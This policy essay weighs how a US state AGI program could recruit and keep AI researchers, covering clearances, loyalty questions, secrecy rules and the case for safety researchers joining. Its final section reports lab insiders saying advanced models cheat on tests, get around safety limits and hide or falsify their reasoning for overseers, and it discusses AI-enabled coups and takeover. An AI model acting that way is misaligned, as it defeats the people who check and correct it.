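Using publication records, Xie and colleagues counted about 900 scientists of Chinese descent who moved their affiliations out of the United States in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021. The rise sped up after 2018. Part of it reflects better jobs in China, the pandemic, and growth in the number of Chinese scientists who could leave. *Building a Wall Around Science*, by Robert Flynn and colleagues, found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American PhD program between 2016 and 2019, and that more of them went to other English-speaking countries. Visa trouble and hostile politics began before the China Initiative, so the initiative can't account for the whole drop. Neither study is about government hiring, but both suggest that suspicion affects where people go as well as how they feel.

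### Researchers who could not get a clearance

Many leading researchers would be ineligible before any investigation began, because security clearances ordinarily require American citizenship. The usual figure for how many comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

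About 63 percent came from abroad, if we take the country of someone's first degree as their country of origin. This measure doesn't track citizenship, since some of the 63 percent have become American and some people whose first degree is American are not citizens. It also covers conference authors, so it may underrepresent the people who train frontier models, who publish less. But even if half of those from abroad had been naturalized, nearly a third of the researchers would be ineligible.

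Naturalization wouldn't end the difficulty for everyone. Investigators consider how a foreign government might use an applicant's close relatives abroad, and China can put pressure on parents in a way that Canada can't. A Chinese-born American might therefore wait longer than colleagues and be refused because of a cousin's job.

Governments have made exceptions to these rules for people they badly wanted. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. American rules today let agencies give foreigners with special expertise limited access to classified material for specific projects, but agencies do this sparingly, and the most secret material is excluded. A program could also put foreign staff on unclassified safety research, but that would keep many good people away from the models they were supposed to study.

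### An essay about the president's priorities

The current administration has added something closer to a political test. In May 2025 the White House and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a Merit Hiring Plan with four short essay questions for most civil-service applicants. One asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and priorities, and told them to name one or two that were "significant to you". The plan also includes a final interview with agency leaders to confirm "commitment to American ideals" (Ascher and Harris, 2025, *Trump's 'Merit Hiring Plan' Has a First Amendment Problem*).

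After complaints, OPM softened the plan by letting applicants leave the essays blank without penalty and letting agencies exempt jobs. The hiring manager and agency leadership would still read the answers, Government Executive (2025) reported. Three unions, led by the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), sued in November 2025. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, replied that the essays were strictly optional and that officials could not consider political beliefs in hiring (Kullgren, 2025, *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*).

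The government can reasonably expect employees to be willing to carry out lawful policy, whoever won the election. An AI researcher could answer honestly by naming the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order. But the question is about what matters to the applicant personally, and someone who dislikes everything else the president has done may suspect that an answer about the Genesis Mission will not be enough. Ascher and Harris point to a 1990 Supreme Court ruling that governments may not hire ordinary staff for their politics, although they can apply political tests to certain senior officials.

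The essays also turned out to be less optional than OPM had promised. The unions told the court in April 2026 that applicants could not skip the question on the government's jobs website. An OPM official said that agencies had to change the default setting to make the question compulsory, and that doing so went against OPM's guidance, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Unions Escalate Challenge Over OPM Hiring Essays*. By the unions' figures in the same article, the essays appeared on about half of information technology postings and nearly three-quarters of postings at the Department of Energy, the most likely home for a civilian AGI program. Few scientists at the contractor-run national laboratories would have seen the question.

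On September 11, 2026, federal judge George O'Toole in Boston blocked agencies from asking the question while the case continues. By then it had appeared on more than 70,000 job postings, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions. The judge found that the unions were likely to succeed on free-speech grounds, according to AFSCME (2026), one of the three unions. But he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026). No appeal had been reported by early December, and the final ruling is still to come.

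AFGE's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the question kept some union members from applying for federal jobs they wanted, but it does not give a count. The number of postings that carried the question does not show how many people saw it and decided not to apply. Because some agencies used the essays and others exempted jobs, someone with OPM's application data could compare similar postings with and without them. OPM could make this comparison now, but has not published one.

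### CAISI's short-lived directors

CAISI chose Collin Burns as its director in April 2026. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where few people knew as much as he did about supervising models more capable than their supervisors. A state AGI program would want someone like him, and he had agreed to take the job.

Burns was out within days. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign once the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, according to MeriTalk. But the Commerce Department said he was still going through the process of joining when it picked someone else, and a department official thanked him for his willingness to serve, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

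The two accounts could both be true, since the department could have changed its mind because of Anthropic. Concern about Anthropic wasn't necessarily political, since CAISI tests the company's models and an agency might worry about a director judging a recent employer. But the government could have seen that conflict on his résumé before offering him the job, and could have kept him out of those tests. Nearly everyone who knows how to build a frontier model has worked for one of a handful of companies, so a government quarreling with one of them has to decide whether to still hire people who have worked there.

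His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was not an outsider. He resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that there was no explanation. He may have left for ordinary reasons, so his resignation should not count as evidence of interference. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

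Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House has more recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the center's findings could change to suit the administration or the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, both of which it could use on a budget of $10 million a year. A researcher considering a job there can't know which view is right, or who will be director by the time their clearance arrives.

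### The weekend Anthropic's models went offline

Political decisions can also disrupt the work of people who stay in private labs. On a Thursday in June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that users might be able to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. On Friday night the government imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline.

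In Axios' *They screwed us*, an administration official accused Anthropic of releasing a model it knew people could misuse. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had also threatened controls because a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Someone close to Anthropic said it had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

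Officials had a real security concern, but people familiar with their thinking also talked a great deal about how Anthropic communicated and behaved. One said Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages", and another thought a better attitude from the company might be the solution. This does not reassure engineers who want decisions about their work to depend on test results.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after about two weeks (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). Anthropic said CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If those tests helped end the controls, they are a reason to work at CAISI, where a small technical team apparently had some influence on a decision worth billions of dollars.

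The affair could push researchers in either direction. Someone at Anthropic might decide they would never want to work for this government. But the affair also made the private lab a less secure alternative, since the government had shown it could take away the lab's main products over a weekend. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so the government could also make it hard for a lab to let its foreign employees work on its own models.

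Anyone who joined because they trusted a particular official would also risk that official leaving or losing authority. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a White House losing David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped its AI policy, while the treasury secretary and the national cyber director argued over who was in charge.

### The case for strict vetting

Espionage is still a real threat. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and were only a few lines of code. He was sure people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the State Department, interviewed lab staff and former intelligence officials for its 2025 report *America's Superintelligence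 Project*. The report concluded that Chinese intelligence had very probably got into the labs already.

Claims of this kind tend to lack names or numbers, and they often come from people who favor a government project. The court case is better evidence, but it concerns one man at one company. But a single well-placed spy might be enough to do serious damage. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union much of the design of the plutonium bomb, and a state AGI program would collect the most valuable secrets in one place. Its managers would be negligent to hire several hundred people based only on their publications.

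Vetting doesn't have to imply that anyone is disloyal. A researcher who loves America and has a mother in Beijing is in a difficult position if Chinese officials visit the mother. Identifying that risk beforehand protects the researcher as well as the program.

A better objection is that vetting misses spies and flags innocent people. Fuchs passed British checks. Aldrich Ames, who was American-born, passed two polygraph tests while selling CIA secrets to Moscow. A botched espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, led to wider polygraph testing at the weapons laboratories, and the US National Academies studied the tests in 2003. Their report gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. An optimistically accurate test set to catch eight of the ten would also flag 1,598 innocent people. The same test given to 300 innocent AI researchers would flag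 about 48.

Making the polygraph test more lenient reduces the false alarms to 39 in 10,000, but then it misses eight of the ten spies. The Academies concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening, and worried about losing good staff. Their numbers are a reason not to rely on any single method. Background checks, monitoring of computer use and limits on who can copy a model's weights don't all fail in the same way, and the last two apply to everyone, wherever they were born.

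Tests of political loyalty are a poor way to detect spies. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, was not a radical, and a spy could write a convincing essay about the president's priorities.

### What safeguards could a program offer?

Appeal rights have improved since Dorothy Bailey's day. In 1959 the Supreme Court sided with William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his job when the navy revoked his clearance based on statements from informants he could not question. Today people refused a clearance normally get written reasons and a chance to appeal. But the appeal stays within the executive branch, because the Court held in 1988 that the outside board that reviews federal dismissals can't reconsider a decision to deny a clearance. An appeal can also take a year, which is a long time for an AI researcher to be out of work.

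Such rights depend on someone to enforce them. Ascher and Harris wrote in September 2025 that the board that normally hears federal employees' complaints could not decide cases because the president had removed a member, leaving it without a quorum. The administration was also arguing that the president could constitutionally fire any civil servant for any reason, regardless of what the law said.

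If that argument prevails, fixed terms would protect a program's leaders less than they appear to. Trump already fired the commissioner of labor statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, despite the position's four-year term. A fixed term still makes a removal more conspicuous. If Burns had been ten months into a five-year appointment, his departure would have been harder to pass off as a change of plan.

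Another option is to have a university or nonprofit run the program under contract. The researchers would be its employees rather than the government's, so no official could add an essay question or dismiss an individual scientist directly. If a recruiter could offer only one protection, clearances are the only reason I wouldn't choose this one.

The government would still decide who held a clearance, and Oppenheimer's case shows that revoking one can end someone's role without anybody firing them.

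Congress could also put the program into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to do this for CAISI by making it a permanent unit of NIST. A statute could bar political questions in hiring and require the program to tell Congress whenever it removes a scientist. Severance pay would be a cruder protection but perhaps more convincing, since a researcher whose contract guarantees two years' salary on dismissal doesn't have to trust anyone's intentions.

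### Would a new administration restore trust?

A different president could drop the essay question, appoint a respected director and let that person work without interference. Researchers who object mainly to Trump would probably find government work more attractive almost immediately.

Researchers who worry about what governments do in general have less reason to relax. Truman, a Democrat, started the federal loyalty program in 1947, and Eisenhower, his Republican successor, replaced it with a broader one that also drove out gay employees. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, conceding that it had created a harmful perception of bias, but the House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to bring back a similar program. The Energy Department did not void the decision against Oppenheimer until 2022, 55 years after his death.

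A new administration might also distrust people who had joined the program under Trump, some of whom may have praised his executive orders to get in. Training an AGI could easily take longer than the time left before the inauguration in January 2029, so anyone recruited now should expect to work for at least two presidents. They would therefore value protections that both parties had voted for more than the good behavior of whoever is in office.

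## What could a researcher do after leaving the program?

Anyone who joins a state AGI program will eventually need another job. The obvious employers are the frontier labs, which would hire them for what they know about training models, but much of that knowledge would be secret.

The United States already restricts people who leave sensitive government work:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it restricts | How long it lasts |
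|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy agreement | Everyone with access to classified information, including contractors | Revealing that information | Life, unless an official releases the person in writing |
| Prepublication review | People with access to the most closely held intelligence, and staff of some agencies | Showing related writing to uncleared people without approval | Life |
| Conflict-of-interest limits | Federal employees | Representing others before the government | One year, two years or life, depending on the matter |
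| Limits on foreign work | People in designated intelligence posts | Security work for foreign governments | 30 months, or life for six countries |

None of these rules mentions AI or forbids a job at an American lab, but the first two could make that job hard to do.

### What former staff may say and write

People with access to classified information sign the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312), promising never to reveal such information to anyone unauthorized. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, explains the terms in its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*. The duty continues after the clearance ends, because revealing a secret can still do harm long after the person who knew it has left. It ends for any information the government declassifies. Recruits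 can't negotiate the terms, because agencies may not accept a form whose wording the signer has changed.

The government can ask a court to block a disclosure, sue for damages and claim any money the disclosure earned. The clause about money covers "remunerations, and emoluments" as well as royalties, so read literally, it might cover shares that a lab gave someone for revealing a secret training method. A researcher with $10 million in shares would want a lawyer's opinion, even though this would be an aggressive use of a clause that seems intended for books.

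Form 4414, the agreement for sensitive compartmented information, requires signers to submit certain writing to the government for prepublication review before anyone uncleared sees it. Standard Form 312 alone doesn't require this. The secure rooms in Aschenbrenner's plan are meant to protect sensitive compartmented information, so his core researchers would probably have to sign Form 4414. It covers writing "in any form" that describes such information or that the signer has reason to think derives from it, so a memo to new colleagues at a lab could need approval, as a memoir would. In 1988 GAO, Congress's audit agency, testified that a growing number of current and former employees had signed such agreements.

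The courts have strongly supported prepublication review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still gave the government all his profits, because he had broken his promise to submit the manuscript. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials argued that the review systems of four agencies were vague, slow and arbitrary. One of them, former navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for the Pentagon to review his book. A federal appeals court found the systems reasonable, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

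Under Form 4414, the government promises to respond within 30 working days when someone submits a manuscript for review. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, had signed two of these agreements as well as Standard Form 312, according to a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. His lawyer contacted the reviewing official at the end of 2019, and she did not conclude until April that the manuscript no longer contained classified information. The White House then began a second review, and Bolton published without waiting for it to finish. The judge refused to block the book because it had already shipped across the country, though he thought Bolton had probably broken his agreements. Few AI papers will annoy a president as much as Bolton's memoir did, but one arguing that the government's own model was unsafe might.

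### Whom they may work for

The conflict-of-interest limits in 18 U.S.C. § 207 mainly restrict lobbying. A researcher who worked on the program's contract with OpenAI could never represent OpenAI to the government about that contract. If the contract was only under the researcher's responsibility during their final year, the ban would last two years. Senior staff also may not lobby their old department on any matter for a year. That rule applies to staff paid above a threshold of a little under $200,000, so a well-paid government researcher could fall just above it.

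All of them could still take a job at OpenAI the day after leaving and train models there. They could also give the government purely scientific or technical information on the company's behalf, under procedures the agency accepts. Section 207 mostly doesn't apply to staff of contractor-run laboratories such as Los Alamos, because they aren't federal employees. A stricter procurement law bars officials who ran a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from that contractor for a year, but it would affect a few managers and hardly any researchers.

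Section 3073a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code bars people leaving designated intelligence posts from doing security-related work for any foreign government for 30 months. The ban on working for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria is permanent. The law also covers contractors, and a deliberate violation can bring five years in prison. These limits followed a 2019 Reuters investigation, which found that former National Security Agency staff had helped the United Arab Emirates hack its critics. ICD 712, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, puts them into practice.

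Whether this law would cover an AGI program depends on who ran it. It probably wouldn't cover a science laboratory under the Energy Department, but it could cover a program under the director of national intelligence. An American who left the intelligence program might need a waiver to test models' hacking abilities at Britain's AISI. The agency head can grant a waiver for up to five years if the work won't harm national security, but time under the waiver doesn't count toward the 30 months.

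The ban also covers companies that a foreign government controls or finances "in whole or in major part". MalaysiaNow (2022) reported that this might include companies in which state investment funds hold stakes, depending on how officials read the law. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Gulf state investors, though a small minority stake shouldn't bring a company under the ban. If researchers served in the program as members of the military, they would also be subject to a law, described in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, that bars former members of the military from doing security work for countries of concern.

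### When the secret is a skill

These rules developed around spies, officials and weapons designers. A physicist who left Los Alamos for a university could avoid the secret details of bomb design and still do physics. An AI researcher who moved from a state program to a lab would do almost the same job, so avoiding the secret details would be harder.

The secrets would be things like which data to leave out, how to keep a large training run stable, or which promising idea failed after three months of work. The failed ideas may be the hardest to keep secret, because a researcher who knows a method doesn't work will steer a new team away from it, perhaps without meaning to, and without being allowed to explain why.

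Standard Form 312 forbids revealing secrets but doesn't mention using them. In theory a researcher could use a secret method without telling anyone, but colleagues at a lab read each other's code, so using it would probably reveal it. ISOO warns that someone who confirms classified information already in a newspaper may be making another unauthorized disclosure. So if a colleague independently suggested one of the program's secret methods, the researcher might not be able to say that it works.

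Courts have disagreed about a similar problem in ordinary employment law. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo executive from starting work at a competitor for several months, on the theory that he could not help using PepsiCo's plans. California's courts reject that theory, and in 2020 one of them struck down a trading firm's confidentiality terms because they were broad enough to bar a former employee from securities trading permanently.

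Labs often hire from each other despite trade secrets, and the risk is manageable when the worst likely outcome is a lawsuit between companies. But a researcher who leaves a state program could go to prison for revealing classified methods to a new employer. Even if the government never forbids frontier work, a lab's lawyers could prevent it by advising managers to assign the researcher to something else.

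### California and London

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so an engineer can leave one San Francisco lab on Friday and join another on Monday. Many engineers expect to be able to move this quickly. But if Congress imposed a waiting period on people leaving the program, it would apply in California too, because state law can't override an act of Congress.

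Britain allows reasonable non-competes. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some British staff from joining competitors for six months, or up to a year for some senior researchers, while continuing to pay them. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind for Microsoft, wrote that someone at DeepMind contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape. Microsoft was competing for the same people, so he had a reason to publicize this. Still, his account suggests that even a year of full pay feels like a punishment to people who think the field will have moved on without them.

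Matt Marx surveyed about 1,000 engineers and interviewed inventors in speech recognition about non-compete agreements for *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011). Some had left their technical field for a while to avoid a lawsuit, which he calls a career detour. Many employers had presented the agreement only after the engineer accepted the job. In *Locked In?* (2022), Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that when Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, job changes rose by 11 percent and pay for new hires by 4 percent. Neither study is about government, but an AGI program would recruit people used to California's rules.

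### China's limits on travel

China is currently the strongest example of a state restricting AI researchers' movement, and it has done so without hiring them. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterward, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to give up their passports.

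By May 2026, China's travel restrictions had spread to more private AI firms. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work that the government considers strategically important needed official approval to travel abroad, and named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that top researchers had to surrender their passports to their employers.

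ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that under formal rules in effect since September 15, citizens who break technology-export rules may be banned from leaving the country if their actions endanger industrial or technological security. Those who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at illegal activity and would not affect ordinary travelers. The approval system for AI staff is broader because it applies to people who have broken no rule.

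On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the system now covers some families. According to a summary of the report by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for short trips. It is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone under restriction. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* raises the possibility that the travel limits may keep secrets in China but drive away the people who would have made the next discoveries. Bloomberg's report, as InternetUA summarized it, suggests that ambitious researchers may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Gifted students in Beijing can still go abroad, but might not be able to once they become important enough. Nobody has published figures on whether more of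 them are leaving.

American rules are much milder. Cleared staff have to report foreign travel, but they don't need an exit permit. But the United States held Qian Xuesen for five years because of what he knew, so a foreign researcher would have reason to worry that a frightened government might do the same to people who could build an AGI.

### What a waiting period would cost

A researcher who earns $1.5 million a year at a lab and joins the program for two years at $200,000 a year would give up $1.3 million a year, or $2.6 million in total. If the researcher then has to stay away from frontier work for another year and spends it in a $300,000 job, perhaps teaching or writing software for a bank, the loss grows by $1.2 million, or 46 percent.

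| Time barred from frontier work | Extra cost | Increase over $2.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $0.6 million | 23% |
| 12 months | $1.2 million | 46% |
| 30 months | $3 million | 115% |

The last row uses the same length as the limit on foreign work. At that length, a researcher would give up more by leaving the program than by serving in it.

A waiting period is hardest on people who come for a short time. Someone who served five years would give up $6.5 million in pay, and a one-year wait would add only 18 percent to that. AISI has done well with senior people who stay about two years, and a long waiting period would especially discourage such recruits.

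These figures leave out taxes and changes in share prices. They also assume that the lab would rehire the researcher at the old salary, which is optimistic after a year away from the frontier. If the program had fallen behind the labs, all three years there would count against the researcher, who would have no papers as evidence of having kept up. Earning $200,000 a year less for the first three years back would cost another $600,000. Some losses are hard to value in dollars, such as missing the year when former colleagues finished a project they had all started together.

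### How service could help a career

Secret work doesn't always hurt people's later careers. Veterans of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, have founded many technology companies, including Gil Shwed's Check Point. Employers can't see what veterans did in the unit, but they know how hard it is to get in. The unit picks some of the most promising teenagers in the country, so many of them would probably have done well anyway. An AGI program with a reputation for hiring only excellent people could give its staff a similar credential.

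James Simons broke codes in the 1960s at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which worked for the NSA. He later started the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies and brought in a former colleague, Leonard Baum. Baum had helped develop a statistical method for inferring hidden states from a sequence of observations. The institute let him publish the mathematics, which became standard in speech recognition. Baum could use his skills in finance partly because the institute had kept the general method separate from its secret uses.

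A security clearance can also be useful to a lab. Several AI companies now supply models for classified networks and need engineers who can work on them. Agencies can usually reactivate a clearance within a couple of years after someone leaves, which saves the company months. Former staff would also know how the government buys and tests AI. But these advantages help with work in government contracting, security and policy, so they may not matter to a researcher who wants to go back to training models.

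### Ways to make leaving easier

The simplest remedy for a waiting period is to pay researchers for it. If a quarter of 300 researchers left each year, covering the whole $1.2 million difference for each of them would cost $90 million, only 7.5 percent of what the White House requested for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office. But a researcher who quit would then receive $1.5 million for the year, compared with $200,000 for staying. DeepMind avoids this problem by continuing to pay people their existing salaries. If the program did the same and let researchers take the $300,000 job as well, they would have $500,000 for the year, still $1 million less than at the lab. As a compromise, the program could let people earn the larger payment gradually, so that nobody could collect all of it after a few months of work.

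Researchers would more easily accept a waiting period if it replaced the lifelong duty of secrecy for most methods. Standard Form 312 already lets an official release a signer from that duty in writing. The program could give each departing researcher a list of what was still secret and when each restriction would end, and release them from the duty for everything else. The list would probably be classified, so a new employer would need a lawyer with a security clearance to read it. This would be cumbersome, but better than leaving the researcher to guess.

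Former staff also need quick answers. Under the law on foreign work, agencies "may" give written opinions on whether a proposed job is allowed. For an AGI program, Congress could require an answer within 30 days and treat silence as approval. It could set the same rule for prepublication review, but this would help more with papers and talks than with daily work, because no office could read every piece of code a lab engineer writes. The program should also show recruits the terms before they resign from their old jobs. According to the U.S. Code, when Congress added the permanent bans in 2022, it required intelligence agencies to tell staff how they could opt out of the affected posts. Congress could give AI researchers the same choice whenever the rules tightened.

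A guaranteed return to a former employer would remove the fear of having no job after the program. American companies have to take back reservists after up to five years of military service, with the seniority they would have had if they had stayed. A similar right for AI researchers would create a conflict of interest, because someone with a job waiting at Anthropic has a stake in decisions about Anthropic. Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect a prospective employer, unless the government grants an exception. The program would have to keep these researchers from working on contracts with their old labs.

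Section 207 already allows the president to waive its limits for officials returning to the contractor-run laboratory they came from, but no more than 25 serving employees may hold such waivers at one time. Congress could extend the waivers to people returning to private labs and raise the cap. But if the state had taken over those labs, the researcher's old job would be part of the program too, so a right to return would be worth very little.

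## Should researchers who worry about AI risk join?

Some researchers believe AGI could escape human control or help a few people seize power. Even if they could accept the pay, secrecy and career risks of a state program, they would still have to decide whether joining would make those outcomes more or less likely.

### What lab staff feared in late 2026

These worries have spread inside the frontier labs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders think researchers can fix this,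 while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by getting around safety limits. Developers used to catch much of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a false version for the people checking it.

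The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" gives no number. But some staff have said similar things in public. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". It also reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and that several colleagues still working there then endorsed his concerns.

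Not all of these fears are reasons to join a state program. Employees who told Mills that executives would choose profits over safety might prefer an employer without shareholders. Those who want training to stop would presumably object to the government doing it too. Some people at the labs propose keeping the strongest models for internal use, which is roughly what a secret state program would do. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Secrecy would keep a model away from criminals but wouldn't help the staff control it.

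### The case for joining

A program would make its most dangerous decisions out of public view, and only insiders could influence them directly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project pause at set points in a model's development: before training, before fine-tuning, before staff use the model in their research, and whenever it gains access to new systems. At each point the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue. Outsiders might never read these documents, so the effectiveness of these checks would depend heavily on who designed the tests and reviewed the results.

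Adding a few cautious people to the staff could change a disproportionate number of decisions. Suppose three randomly chosen staff members settle each safety dispute by majority vote. If a tenth of the staff take the danger seriously, they will have a majority on about 3 percent of panels, and if three-tenths do, on about 22 percent. Real panels aren't random, and a manager who disliked delays could pick agreeable people, but that gets harder as more of the staff take the danger seriously.

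Commercial pressure would be weaker in a state program. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor got ahead. A government that controlled all American AGI development could set one standard for pausing without worrying about domestic rivals, although it would still worry about China.

Researchers in a state program would also have less of a financial stake in whether a model was judged safe. Joe Carlsmith left a philanthropic funder to help write the principles that guide Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he admitted that owning company shares could distort his judgment. A commenter asked why he would take shares at all, when he might someday lose a fortune by concluding that a model was unsafe. A state program has no shares to give, though a recruit who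 kept shares in a former lab would have a similar problem.

Access to the best models is a common argument for working at a private lab. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that safety researchers at these labs may get stronger models, more compute and better-informed collaborators than they would outside. The argument applies to a state program only if the state has the best models, which for now belong to the labs.

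Staff could also refuse to take part in an abuse of power, or report it. In the past, people who seized control of a country needed many soldiers and officials to obey them, and some could refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials. Leaders might train AI systems to obey them personally, give the systems secret loyalties, or keep the most powerful abilities to themselves. Davidson considers this danger about as important as AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, and much more neglected. The engineers who train such systems might be among the last people whose refusal still mattered, and they would be more likely than most to notice if somebody had tampered with the training.

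### The case against joining

Most jobs in an AGI program would help it reach AGI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. 80,000 Hours thinks avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress toward such systems is a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions. Even safety work can speed up progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. Many people regard it as a safety technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. In a state program, a method that made a model follow instructions reliably would also make it more useful to any official with bad intentions.

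Carlsmith writes that, to a first approximation, new employees strengthen whatever their organization is already doing. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but also that people can do good in a harmful organization if their own work pushes in a better direction. This exception also applies to governments, provided recruits keep the job they came for. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. A state program with unfilled engineering posts might do the same, and a recruit who had already left a lab and gone through a security clearance would find it hard to refuse.

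Well-known safety researchers might also make the program look safer than it is by joining. Carlsmith tried to prevent this at Anthropic by publishing his disagreements with the company. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no one has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. A recruit to a state program could publish something similar before starting, but might not be able to say later that things had got worse. Officials have used scientists for reassurance before. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the US government set up its panel of physicists on the use of the atomic bomb partly to appease worried scientists.

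Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith also settled what he could write. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would see losing this freedom as a strong reason to leave. A classified program couldn't offer the same terms because it would require prepublication review. Turner was able to publish a long account of why he resigned from Google DeepMind, but a similar account of a classified program might lead to prosecution.

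Researchers at the labs currently have unusual influence. According to Curi, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped move the company toward accepting regulation. Their influence has limits, however, and OpenAI has fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Top researchers have this influence largely because they are scarce, other labs want to hire them, and they can complain on social media. They would lose the last two advantages in a single state program with a publication ban.

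Managers can overrule safety staff in companies as well as in state programs. 80,000 Hours recounts that OpenAI publicly promised Jan Leike's safety team a fifth of its compute, reportedly didn't provide it, and dissolved the team after he and other senior members left. The public did hear about that dispute, whereas it did not hear Rotblat's reasons for leaving Los Alamos when he left.

People also tend to absorb their colleagues' views. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company and stay in touch with other safety researchers, so they don't gradually stop noticing the risks. Staff of a classified program could keep outside friends but couldn't ask them whether a particular decision seemed reckless.

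### Would one project be safer than several?

A state program that replaced the private labs might do harm even if it was well run. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think that if Western governments combined AGI development into one project, this would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain.

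If there are several projects, each has rivals with the expertise to recognize its misconduct and a reason to expose it. Competition also gets advanced AI to customers sooner and more cheaply, so the rest of society is less badly outmatched. A single project would probably also be closer to the government, because the president would not have to divide limited attention among several. Congress could write checks and balances into the program, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

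They find the effect on racing harder to predict. Merging the labs would reduce racing among American companies and might widen the US lead over China, unless China sped up in response. Slowing down might also be politically hard if the government had justified the project by the need to beat China. The effect on security is just as uncertain, because a single project would be easier to guard but would give China more reason to attack.

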